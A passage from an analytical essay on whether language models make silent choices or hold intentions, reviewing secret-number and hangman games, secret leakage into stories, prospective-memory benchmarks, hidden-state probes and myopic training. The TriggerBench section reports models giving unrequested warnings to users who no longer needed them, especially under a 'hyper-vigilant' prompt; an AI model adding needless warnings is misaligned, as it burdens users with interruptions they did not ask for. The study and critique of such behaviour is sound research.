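The paper's controls weaken the case that GPT-4o had no object in mind. When the researchers named the object at every step, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 trials. When they also gave it the correct order of the reference objects by size, weight and so on, it failed in 145. Many of the contradictions must therefore come from mistakes in the comparisons or from the length of the conversation. Huang and colleagues argue that keeping the object in mind is the main bottleneck. Naming the object does help,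 particularly when the model also has the rankings (with the rankings but not the name, it failed in 194 trials). But the improvement is too small for difficulty keeping the object in mind to explain most of the failures.

Luo and colleagues, in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a similar riddle game and found that the model's secret target shifted from turn to turn. They copied the conversation at different points and asked in each copy what the target was. Shkolnikov objects that "shifted" assumes there was a target to begin with. A model that makes up an answer each time will also appear to change its target. In his experiment, answers to repeated questions changed in a similar way when the model had been free to choose silently, but hardly changed when the text stated the choice.

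Huang and colleagues' third game adapts a number trick in which the player has to manipulate the secret as well as remember it. The player thinks of four numbers, say 3, 8, 1 and 5, and repeats them to get

3 8 1 5 3 8 1 5

The player moves some numbers from the front to the back. Moving one gives

8 1 5 3 8 1 5 3

Next, the player takes the first three and puts them somewhere in the middle of the rest:

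3 8 8 1 5 1 5 3

The first and last numbers now match, as they would for any four starting numbers. The player sets the first one aside. The remaining steps always discard all the others except the last, so the player ends up with two 3s.

An earlier version of the paper gives results for 150 trials per model. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, named two matching numbers in 39 trials, and the three versions of GPT-4o did so in zero to four. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 and o3-mini in 145.

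Neither result is strong evidence about silent choices. The prompts scripted the model's replies during the trick, so a reasoning model could do all its reasoning after the final question. It could pick four numbers at that point, work through the steps in writing and get the right answer without having chosen any earlier. A model could also pass by naming the same number twice. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved the number 7, which suggests that habit played a part.

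### Hangman with private notes

In hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model that sees only the conversation cannot do the first player's job. Suppose the board shows "ca_" and the other player guesses T. The model must fill in the T if the secret word is "cat", but say there is no T if the word is "cap". Because the conversation is the same in both cases, the model's probability of giving each reply is also the same, so it can't be right about both words.

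Baldelli and colleagues present this as a proof that such a model cannot both keep a word secret and answer consistently, but I think it rules out only a secret that differs between identical conversations. A model whose weights always lead it to "cat" after a given opening could answer every guess correctly, and the other player could not tell from the transcript which word it was. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do use a fixed word in this way.

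Their experiment tests this well. A simple program plays against the model and guesses letters for four turns. The researchers then copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they ask whether the word is a particular candidate. The candidates are the revealed word and several others that fit the board equally well. The model passes if it says "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the rest, and hasn't already given the word away. As in the number game, any silent choice must be the same in every branch, but it could vary between games because the model writes its own replies.

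In a second game, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, as it might to help a medical student practise diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that each model passed. GPT-OSS is a family of open models from OpenAI.

| Game and what the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
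| Hangman, with its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, with private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, with its earlier reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, with private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

These are reasoning models, so they may well have written down a word in their private reasoning at the start of the game. In the conversation-only condition, the researchers deleted that reasoning after each turn, as ordinary chat services often do, so a model could have chosen a word and then lost it. When the researchers kept the reasoning, the models passed most hangman games.

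The private notes are a short text, usually under 100 tokens, that the model rewrites after each turn and the other player can't see. They work nearly as well as keeping all the reasoning, or better, and take up about a tenth of the space. Four existing memory systems, which save and look up parts of the conversation, didn't help in hangman (0 to 14 percent), presumably because the secret word never appeared in the conversation. With notes, the model's choice is a written plan hidden from the user, so these results don't show that the model can hold a plan without writing it down.

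The failures differ between models. When asked about candidates, GPT-OSS 20B tended to answer "no" to all of them, including the word it revealed in another branch. GPT-OSS 120B often answered "yes" to several in hangman. Qwen3 32B frequently revealed the illness in the diagnosis game, which may help explain why it scored only 18 percent even with its notes. A low score can therefore mean that the model had no secret, answered "no" to everything, or had a secret but revealed it.

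### Secrets that are already in the prompt

Once a secret is in the text, models have the opposite problem. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word such as "violin" and asked them to write a short story without mentioning it or hinting at it. A second copy of the model then read two stories, each written with a different secret, and tried to pick the one written with a given word as its secret. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

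The secret words never appeared in the stories, but the guesser was right 78 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a separate test with 20 guesses per story, Opus named the exact word for 14 of 30 stories.

Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word mostly pushed the stories toward its opposite. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. The guesser now picked the correct story only 25 percent of the time for Opus and 9 percent for GPT-5.4. These scores are so far below chance that reversing the guesser's answers would identify most of the secrets.

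Short jokes did not reveal the secret word. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the text could not show which of those words it had been given. A story involves many more choices, such as the setting and the characters' jobs, and a word in the prompt can influence each of them slightly. Telling the model to focus on a second word, rather than the secret, shifted some of the influence to that word. For Llama 4, the guesser's accuracy on the real secret fell to 51 percent, while it identified the second word 71 percent of the time.

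This is some evidence that information a model never states can shape a long piece of text. It doesn't show planning, because the word stays in the prompt and the model can attend to it at every step. Holtzman and West repeated the experiment with words each model had picked itself and found similar leakage, but they also put the word in the prompt before the story began.

The leakage suggests another way to look for silent choices. An experimenter could ask a model to think of a word and write a story, then ask for the word both after the story and in a copy of the conversation that stops before it. The copy is needed because a model that can read its own story could name a word that suits it. If the answers from the copy matched the story's theme more often than chance, the model might have settled on the word before writing. The experimenter would also need to vary the opening of the conversation,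 since otherwise a word the model usually picks could account for every match.

### Could a choice be there anyway?

The most obvious objection to the number game is that "No" is usually the right answer, since a guess from 1 to 10 is wrong nine times out of ten. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that models answer according to how likely such a guess is to be right. If so, a model that had settled on 7 might still answer "No" to 7, and its total would be zero, the same as for a model that had settled on nothing. The zeros in their results are therefore weak evidence that the models hadn't chosen a number. Open questions such as "Which one did you choose?" avoid this problem, and Shkolnikov's models still spread their answers over the ten options.

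Scripting the replies doesn't stop an ordinary model from making a silent choice, because a network computes the same hidden states for a sentence whether it or an experimenter wrote it. Scripting does put reasoning models at a disadvantage, because they would normally have reasoned before replying. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't solve the problem, but their number game let the models reason only after the question arrived. The hangman results suggest that reasoning at the start helps a great deal if the model still has access to it later.

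Asking a network to pick freely may also be unfair, because it has nothing random to draw on before it samples a token. It might be able to store a number but have no way to pick one. A fairer test could begin each game with a different string of random letters, so that the silent choice could vary between games, and then copy each game into branches, as Baldelli and colleagues did. A model that could choose in this way would give the same number in every branch of one game, but different numbers in different games.

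Some people have taken failures in these games as evidence that language models aren't conscious. Others reply that the model is like someone with amnesia who reads in a transcript that they picked a number yesterday but can't remember which. The comparison works well for a reasoning model whose reasoning the chat service has deleted, but less well for Shkolnikov's experiment, where later positions had access to every hidden state from the earlier text, including those at "DONE". The games bear more directly on whether we should believe a model when it writes that it has thought of a number, and on this evidence we generally shouldn't.

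A choice could still exist in the hidden states without reaching the answer. For example, if the choice first appears in a late layer, later positions may have enough layers left to name it but too few to compare it with an elephant. In Shkolnikov's test, the model only had to name the option, so late storage is a less convincing explanation there.

Looking inside the network would help to settle this. An experimenter could train a probe on conversations that state the secret number, then apply it to the "DONE" confirmation in games where the model was supposed to choose silently. If the probe finds a number there, the experimenter could then use activation patching to replace the hidden states at "DONE" with those from a conversation in which the secret was 3, and ask the model for its number. If the model answers "3", it can store a number at that position and read it back, so it would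 fail in the ordinary game because it never picked one. If the patch has no effect, the models that kept to a stated choice were probably rereading the number in the prompt.

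## Strategies and instructions set before the task arrives

Language models seem unable to choose a secret number without writing it down, but they reliably keep to one once it is in the conversation. Something similar might hold for instructions. If a user writes "finish the form when the portal posts it", the instruction is in the text from the start, and the model only has to act on it when the form appears, perhaps many steps later. Models can also write strategies for themselves before they have seen the whole task. In both cases, researchers can measure whether the written instruction or strategy affects what the model does later.

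### A simulated week of errands

Psychologists test prospective memory with Virtual Week, a board game in which players go through imaginary days and have to remember errands. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) turns it into a text simulation for *agents*, language models that act over many steps. At each of the week's 80 steps, the agent reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities and can also carry out errands from a menu.

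In one step, the agent is making breakfast, and its menu of errands includes taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form and picking up a hold. Only the antibiotic is due. The form becomes due when an appointment portal posts it, and the agent can find that out only by querying the portal. Some entries are lures that are never due. Other errands span several days, and later messages cancel, reschedule or replace some of them.

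The main measure is an F1 score, which penalises both forgetting and acting at the wrong time:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the errands the agent carried out when they were due, $FP$ those it carried out when they weren't, and $FN$ the due errands it left out. Suppose three errands are due, and the agent carries out one of them plus an irrelevant one. Then $TP=1$, $FP=1$ and $FN=2$, so the score is 40 percent. The actual score uses totals for the whole week.

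Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight configurations. In the best configuration, the models averaged 65.1 percent. The abstract attributes this figure to a GPT-5.4 agent, but the detailed results show that GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 percent in that configuration. The table's counts are totals for all eight models, and it leaves out two configurations that only rescored the helper agents' suggestions by voting.

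| Configuration | Average F1 (%) | Errands at the wrong time | Cross-day errands done on time (%) | Checks of the clock, portal, etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0 | 199 | 44.6 | 106 |
| With a to-do list | 62.8 | 134 | 37.5 | 118 |
| With nudges the agent can switch on | 65.1 | 178 | 50.0 | 130 |
| With automatic nudges every hour | 56.6 | 422 | 32.1 | 172 |
| With automatic nudges every half hour | 57.8 | 489 | 35.7 | 203 |
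| Coordinator with three helper agents | 45.2 | 273 | 10.7 | 1,661 |

The nudges were suggestions that the agent check the clock, the portal and similar sources. The advantage of optional nudges depends heavily on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0 to 71.9 percent. Without that model, the averages are 64.1 percent for optional nudges, 65.0 for the to-do list and 62.6 for the single agent. Each model ran only once in each configuration, so small differences may be noise.

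The to-do list is the closest thing here to a plan that the agent writes for itself. The agent rewrote it at every step, with at most five entries. The list helped six of the eight models but hurt the two that had scored highest without it. Overall, agents completed slightly fewer cross-day errands on time with the list (21 of 56) than without it (25). The list's format may partly explain this. The instructions told agents to identify each errand by its menu number, but the simulation reshuffles those numbers every day, so an entry carried overnight could point to the wrong errand.

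Agents did worst when the cue was somewhere they had to look, such as the portal or an inbox. Excluding errands that needed only the clock, no configuration in the table completed more than 15.8 percent of these on time. This result is weak evidence about memory, because an agent that never opens the portal can't know that the form is ready, however well it remembers the errand. The menu also makes remembering easier by repeating the text of the errands at every step, so the agent only has to recognise when an errand is due.

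### Warnings the user didn't ask for

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when an earlier remark becomes important. In one conversation, the user mentions that they will share their screen in a video meeting with a client. After some unrelated messages, they write that their part of the presentation is over and that they are about to open their bank's website. The model should warn them to stop sharing their screen first.

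Each scenario has up to three versions. The *clean* version is the one just described. In the *overloaded* version, the final message also asks how long a rent payment usually takes to show as completed. In the *resolved* version, the user has already stopped sharing, so the model should not give the warning. The benchmark has 1,265 test conversations, which cover forgotten objects, deadlines, rules that users set for themselves, interrupted work and unsafe shortcuts in code. GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the warning. On a sample of 104 replies, it agreed with each of two human annotators more than 93 percent of the time.

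The table gives the percentage of correct replies, which means a warning in the first two columns and no warning in the third.

| Model | Clean | Overloaded | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 92.8 | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8 | 64.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

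The models that omit the fewest needed warnings also give the most unnecessary ones. Overall accuracy hides this because 976 of the 1,265 conversations call for a warning, so a model that gave the relevant warning every time, needed or not, would score 77 percent. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 83 percent.

These warnings also partly reflect a general strategy set before the task arrived. In most of the conversations, the model had system prompt instructions to watch for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines, broken rules and unfinished tasks, and to treat a reminder as better than letting the user forget. Zhang and colleagues changed this strategy in a smaller experiment with 260 conversations. When they told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant", its accuracy rose from 60 to 88 percent on clean conversations and from 19 to 65 percent on overloaded ones, but fell from 88 to 53 percent on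 resolved ones. When they told GPT-5.2 that unnecessary warnings would be heavily penalised, its accuracy rose from 42 to 55 percent on resolved conversations but fell from 92 to 57 percent on overloaded ones.

An instruction at the start of a conversation can therefore change how a model behaves at the end of it. But the instruction mostly changed how often the models warned, and did little to improve how accurately they identified when a warning was needed.

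### Why models miss the moment

A model might fail to give a warning because it has lost track of the earlier remark. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added a direct question to the same conversations, such as where the user had left a laptop charger. GPT-4o answered at least 98 percent of these questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Its accuracy at giving warnings was over 90 percent when the conversation contained only the relevant remark and the final message, but under 40 percent at 100,000 tokens. The model could still recall the remark when asked about it, but often didn't use it when responding to the final message.

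The wording of that message seems to matter, since models did much better when it shared words with the original remark. For example, a user may say they mustn't place any takeout order over 50 dollars, then ask for a sushi platter costing 85 dollars. In scenarios about rules like this one, GPT-4o still gave about 90 percent of the warnings at 100,000 tokens. In the scenarios about objects, deadlines and interrupted work, the two messages almost never shared a content word, and accuracy fell sharply.

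Asking for a reminder also improves accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the original remark that asked for a heads-up if the user seemed to have forgotten, without saying when that might happen. In scenarios about objects and other changes of state, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 57.4 to 100 percent on clean conversations, and from 31.5 to 80.6 percent with about 40,000 tokens of conversation. The request may lead the network to compute something at that point for later positions to use, such as a representation of a pending reminder. Or the request may be easier to retrieve and use at later positions than a passing remark. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

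Models also did better when they wrote their own reply to the remark instead of receiving a scripted one. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the way people better remember what they have produced themselves. A simpler explanation is that the model's reply sometimes repeats the remark, which gives later positions a second copy to attend to.

The extra question in overloaded conversations also reduces accuracy, even though the rest of the final message stays the same. In another test of overload, a Qwen model worked on a competition maths problem between the remark and the final message, and its written reasoning stayed in the conversation. As the average length of that reasoning rose from about 3,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at giving warnings fell from about 76 to 40 percent. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gave the warning 47.1 percent of the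 time after solving the problem and 37.8 percent after failing.

Zhang and colleagues take this gap as evidence that warnings measure "spare reasoning capacity" and that failed attempts leave less of it. The evidence is fairly weak. Even if we treat the 415 runs as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is about −1 to 19 percentage points. The runs aren't independent, because they share only 30 maths problems, and the problems the model failed may have differed in other ways.

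### Keeping track of what is pending

If models often have the information but don't act on it, a better memory system should help them decide when an intention applies. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one called Pro-Memory, described in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*. For each pending intention, it records the goal, any condition for acting, whether the intention applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. When a new message arrives, the model compares it with those supporting messages and decides whether to act, wait or look up a missing fact, or whether the intention has already been fulfilled or withdrawn. The system removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it.

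In one run, a user wanted to call an insurance desk at a set time but later cancelled the call. Pro-Memory dropped the intention and did nothing when the original time came. A competing memory system still proposed the call, because it retrieved an old message about it without detecting that the message was out of date.

Bei and colleagues tested Pro-Memory on the simulated week with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Its average F1 score was 73.2 percent, compared with 47.9 percent without a memory system and 69.5 percent for the best competitor, in which a second agent decides when to insert reminders. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward Pro-Memory because, for two of the five models, it also used feedback from the benchmark's scorer on earlier days, which the competitors didn't receive. In repeated runs on three models without that feedback, it beat the strongest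 competitor by an average of 1.94 points. The lead was 11.49 points on a second benchmark, in which an agent follows someone's coding or writing and decides when to offer help.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from storing intentions. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard every pending intention whenever a new event arrived, scores on the simulated week fell by only about two points. The agent could still see the errands in the menu, so it may have had little need for a separate list. Checking the evidence before acting seems to have been more useful, since removing the links to supporting messages lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 8.45 points and more than doubled its rate of false alarms.

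In a small test of reusing strategies across tasks, the system also used the scorer's feedback after each simulated day to select general checks, such as making sure that the cue had occurred, and applied them on later days. This raised the average lead from 1.94 to 3.90 points and reduced false alarms from about 14 to 10 per 100 steps, but it made almost no difference on the second benchmark. The system selected the checks before the next day's errands arrived, but the model reread them at each decision. The checks also came from a fixed list of four, so the model didn't invent a strategy.

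### Plans written while waiting

An agent that runs a web search or trains a machine learning model has to wait for the result. *IdleSpec* (2026) describes a method that uses this time to draft plans. Some drafts propose the next step if the result is useful, and others propose a different approach if the attempt fails. When the result arrives, the agent sees it alongside the drafts and decides what to do.

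The method builds on *sleep-time compute*, a 2025 approach in which a model starts working on a context before the user's question arrives. That approach works best when the model can predict the question, which is harder when the missing information is a search result. The next table gives average accuracy on GAIA and FRAMES, two sets of questions that require tools and web searches.

| Model | No work while waiting | Sleep-time compute | IdleSpec |
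|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9% | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2% | 29.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% | 50.1% | 55.6% |

IdleSpec's developers ran all of these tests. They used sleep-time compute in a setting it wasn't designed for, so the middle column isn't a fair measure of that method in general. On a benchmark of 22 machine learning competitions, Gemini 2.5 Flash won medals in 45.5 percent with IdleSpec and 36.4 percent without it, a difference of two competitions.

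On the middle level of GAIA, planning early saved the agent time, but the plans were no better than those it made later. Qwen3.5-4B answered 31.8 percent of the questions correctly with IdleSpec and 32.2 percent when it wrote a new plan after each result. With IdleSpec, it wrote about 11,250 tokens per question, nearly half of them while waiting for results. Planning after each result took about 12,230 tokens per question, all of them written when the agent could have been moving on to its next step.

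The method also has to decide which kind of plan to draft. After each result, the model forecasts whether it will make progress or need to recover. A program outside the network keeps a count of each forecast, starting both at one, and draws a number $\hat p$ before each new draft:

$$\hat p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$$

$\alpha$ is the count for progress and $\beta$ the count for recovery. If $\hat p$ is above 0.5, the agent drafts a plan that assumes progress. After three forecasts of progress and one of recovery, $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=2$, so the agent drafts such a plan about 81 percent of the time. This preference carries over between steps because it is stored in the program's counts, not in the model. On FRAMES, this method was 65.3 percent accurate. Choosing at random was only slightly less accurate, at 63.3 percent, and always following the latest forecast gave 60.7 percent.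 The test used only 50 questions, so these differences may not be meaningful.

### Do agents stick to their own plans?

In the same test, *IdleSpec* varied how closely the agent had to follow its drafts. The agent answered 65.3 percent of the questions correctly when it could use the drafts as suggestions, 59.3 percent when it had to pick a single draft, and 57.3 percent when it had to carry out all of them. It also scored 57.3 percent with no drafts.

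An agent can reasonably abandon a plan it wrote before seeing the result, but a draft it can ignore without consequence lacks the stability that Bratman requires of an intention, so the drafts are closer to a list of options. These figures also measure accuracy, not how often the agent followed a draft when it was free to choose.

To measure commitment, an experimenter could have one agent write a plan and then offer it a slightly better alternative. A second agent would get the same information and the same alternative but write no plan. If the first agent turned down the alternative more often than the second, the written plan would have affected its choice. The experimenter would also need a third group that reads the same plan with another author's name on it, because an agent might follow any plan in its prompt, whether or not it wrote the plan itself.

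No experiment in this section has a model choose a strategy before it sees the task and then compares its performance or hidden states with those of a control that made no choice. Zhang and colleagues' "hyper-vigilant" prompt comes close, but the researchers chose the strategy. IdleSpec's agents write their own plans, but they already know the question and lack only the next result. In both cases, the strategy also stays in the text. The steering experiment proposed earlier, which uses quadratic equations, is designed to avoid this.

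### Is re-reading the same as remembering?

These benchmarks can show whether a stored intention affects behaviour at the right time. But the model can read the original remark, to-do list or draft, so the results can't establish that it held anything outside the text.

One reply is that this is the wrong thing to require. Apart from its weights, a language model has only the text and the states it has computed from that text, so it remembers by re-reading. People rely on written reminders too, and we would still say that someone who needs a diary to remember a dentist's appointment intends to go. This reply seems right if we want to know whether an assistant is reliable, because the user needs the warning to come in time and doesn't care how the model produced it.

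It is less convincing on whether the model planned ahead, because "re-reading" could describe two different processes. When the network first processed the remark about sharing a screen, it may have computed that the user would need a warning before opening anything private, and stored that in the cache. Or the cache may represent only that the user is sharing a screen, and the network may detect the danger only when the user mentions the bank. That would be improvisation from a stored record, whereas the first process would involve something like a delayed intention. Both would produce the same warning and receive the same score.

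Models do better when the final message shares words with the original remark, which fits the second process well. This result doesn't rule out the first process, since a model could prepare a warning and then fail to retrieve it because the final message is worded too differently from the remark.

An experimenter could learn more by letting the model process the conversation normally up to the final message, then blocking tokens from that message onwards from attending to the original remark or any later text that repeats it. If the model still warned the user more often than in a conversation that never contained the remark, positions in between must have carried some information forward. The experimenter would then have to find out whether those positions represented an intention to warn the user or only the fact that the user was sharing a screen.

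## Reading future text from hidden states

To test whether a model's hidden state partway through a conversation represents an intention to warn the user, an experimenter would probably start with a probe. Researchers have trained probes to predict many things that a model hasn't written yet, such as the length of its reply or the animal in its story. The probes usually do better than guessing, possibly because the model has planned its text. But they might also succeed without any planning, because the prompt makes some replies more likely than others or because information that helps with the next word happens to help with later ones.

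### What probes predict from a prompt

In *Future Lens*, an early example from 2023, Pal and colleagues recovered tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state. As Hanna and Ameisen point out, they didn't call this planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, do use the word. They trained probes on the hidden states at the end of a prompt to predict six properties of the reply:

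- its length in tokens;
- the number of steps in a maths solution;
- which animal appears in the next sentence of a story;
- which multiple-choice option the model picks after a short explanation;
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual claim matches the truth.

The main experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models, which lack the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the hidden states, let the model write its most probable reply and labelled the result. They trained the probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, on 60 percent of the examples. They used another 20 percent to choose the probe's size and which layer of the language model it read, and tested it on the rest.

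A probe can sometimes succeed by reading only the next token. If a model is about to answer in French, for example, a probe that detects the language can predict "oui" or "non" instead of "yes" or "no". To avoid such shortcuts, Dong and colleagues told the models to explain before answering and excluded stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words.

The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and actual values, where 1 means the probe put the replies in exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship. Each range covers four models.

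| Property and type of model | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Reply length, chat models | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Reply length, base models | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Number of steps, chat models | 0.67 to 0.82 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Number of steps, base models | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.66 |

The probes also beat random guessing on the other four properties. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time for the four animals, 20 percent for the five answer options and 50 percent for each of the last two tasks.

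Random guessing is a weak baseline here because someone who had never used the model could rank many replies by length just by reading the prompts. A request for an essay on the oceans, for example, will usually get a longer reply than a question about the capital of France. A better baseline would be a classifier given only the prompt's text. If it did as well as the probe, the probe might only be detecting what kind of question the user asked. Dong and colleagues argue that the information can't come from simple statistical correlations in the input because it builds up over the layers. But the network's representation of the question also builds up over those layers, so the buildup doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting the kind of question.

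The last two properties are especially poor evidence of planning. A model that gets a medical question wrong presumably didn't plan to, and the probe may simply have detected that the question was hard.

Dong and colleagues also added examples in which they cut a reply off several tokens before the animal, answer or ending appeared. If the test set includes these examples, the scores overstate how much a probe can predict from the prompt alone.

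When the researchers applied the probes at later points in a reply, accuracy at predicting the animal started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They suggest that the model first outlines its reply, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the outline. The dip has other possible explanations. The model can still use the cached states from the end of the prompt, so positions in the middle don't need their own copy of a plan. The format of the information might also change during the reply, which would make the same probe less accurate even though the information was still there.

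Dong and colleagues also asked the models, in separate runs, to estimate the length of their replies or name the animal they would write about. The models did much worse than the probes, and the researchers conclude that hidden states contain more planning information than the models can report. However, each probe was trained on many labelled examples of that model's replies, whereas the model had at most a few examples in its prompt. The probes could therefore have done better by learning what the model tends to write, even if the model had no plan to report.

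### What happens when the animal's hidden state is replaced

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and then tested whether the information affected the story. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked models to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They kept only the four most common animals for each model and trained probes in much the same way. With Llama 3 8B, one of the original models, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, similar to the original result. Probes scored close to 0.6 on Qwen-3 8B and 32B, and below 0.5 on the other Qwen-3 models.

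Next, they paired prompts that led to different animals, such as a fox and an owl. As the model processed the last token of the fox prompt, they replaced its hidden state at every layer with the corresponding one from the owl prompt. If those states determined the animal, the model should write about an owl. Every model they tested switched to the second prompt's animal less than 10 percent of the time, and wrote about any different animal less than 30 percent of the time.

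Even these changes may not mean that the patch transferred a choice of animal. Replacing the whole state also makes the model begin its sentence with the second prompt's first word. Opening with "High" instead of "As" might itself lead to a different animal.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the model chose the animal at an earlier position. Later positions could then read the choice from there, and the state at the last token would hold only an unused copy. But Dong and colleagues claimed to find the plan in the states at the end of the prompt, which seem to have little effect on which animal appears.

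Hanna and Ameisen also found that the text before the animal was usually generic. In one story, a small, curious fox darts into a garage. Many animals could be small and curious, so the model didn't need to choose a fox before writing those words, and the sentence gives no sign of backward planning.

### Two reasons to expect useful information

A hidden state can help predict later text even if the model hasn't made a choice. Wu and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs.

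On the breadcrumbs account, information that the network uses to predict the next word also helps it predict later words, even if training never encouraged it to prepare for them. In a report on a football match, for example, the topic helps predict both the next word and words 20 tokens later. Pre-caching would mean computing something specifically for later use. If a text says that Anna was born in 1950 and Ben in 1985, the network might calculate the 35-year gap as soon as it reads "1985" because a later sentence may mention it, even though the next token is only a full stop.

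A probe could succeed in either case. To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues changed the training so that it did not encourage the network to prepare for later tokens.

### Training a model to ignore the future

To decide how to adjust the weights, training uses the *gradient*, which measures how the prediction error changes with each weight. The network uses the same weights at every position, but for bookkeeping we can pretend that each position has its own copy. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ the expected error in the prediction made at position $j$. The gradient of the total error is then

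$$\nabla_{\theta}\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

For a text with three positions, this gives six terms. Three measure how the computation at a position affects the prediction made there ($j=i$). The other three measure how the computation at the first position affects the second and third predictions, and how the computation at the second affects the third ($j>i$). Only these three can encourage pre-caching.

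*Myopic training* removes the terms with $j>i$. The network can still attend to earlier positions and learn to use the information there, but training doesn't adjust the earlier computation to improve later predictions. Any information at earlier positions that helps later predictions must therefore be breadcrumbs.

Wu and colleagues then compared the errors of a myopic model and an ordinary one, and called the difference the *myopia gap*. The larger the gap, the more models benefit from preparing for later tokens.

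### A task that requires preparation

To check that the method works, Wu and colleagues invented a task in which preparation is clearly useful. At each position $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n$$

The network has to copy the current number when the switch is 0, and add up the sines of ten times each of the previous ten numbers when it is 1. The best strategy for a two-layer network is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer as soon as $x_n$ arrives, even though the current output never depends on it. Later positions can then add up the stored sines in the second layer. Without this step, the network would have to compute ten sines from the raw numbers in a single layer.

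| How often the network needs the sum | Error with ordinary training | Error with myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of positions | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26 on this scale. The myopic models did little better, while the ordinary ones almost solved the task. In the first row, the network still learned to compute the stored sines, even though the task requires the sum so rarely that the network never uses about 90 percent of them.

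Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary models had stored $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer. The probes couldn't have computed the sine from $x_n$ themselves, because the two have almost no linear relationship. They are therefore much better evidence than a probe for reply length, which might predict the length from the question.

### How much preparation ordinary text needs

Wu and colleagues next trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss in the table measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

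| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, but reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11 percent lower on average than the ordinary model did. It still gained most of the benefit of earlier text, which reduced its loss by 1.93, compared with 2.05 for the ordinary model.

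The third row tests whether the ordinary model gives up present accuracy to prepare for future tokens. The model in this row could use all the ordinary model's preparations while devoting its own computation to the next token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower, so the ordinary model was giving up very little accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens at this scale.

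On longer texts, the myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one near the beginning, where there was little earlier text to draw on, but soon fell behind. This fits the idea that preparation slightly hurts performance at first and helps it later.

The team also tested larger models from the Pythia family, and the gap widened as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers started with models that had already had ordinary training, then trained them further with either the ordinary or the myopic method. The results therefore show how well each model adapted to myopic training, not how well it would have done if it had never learned to pre-cache. Larger models may have had more pre-caching to unlearn.

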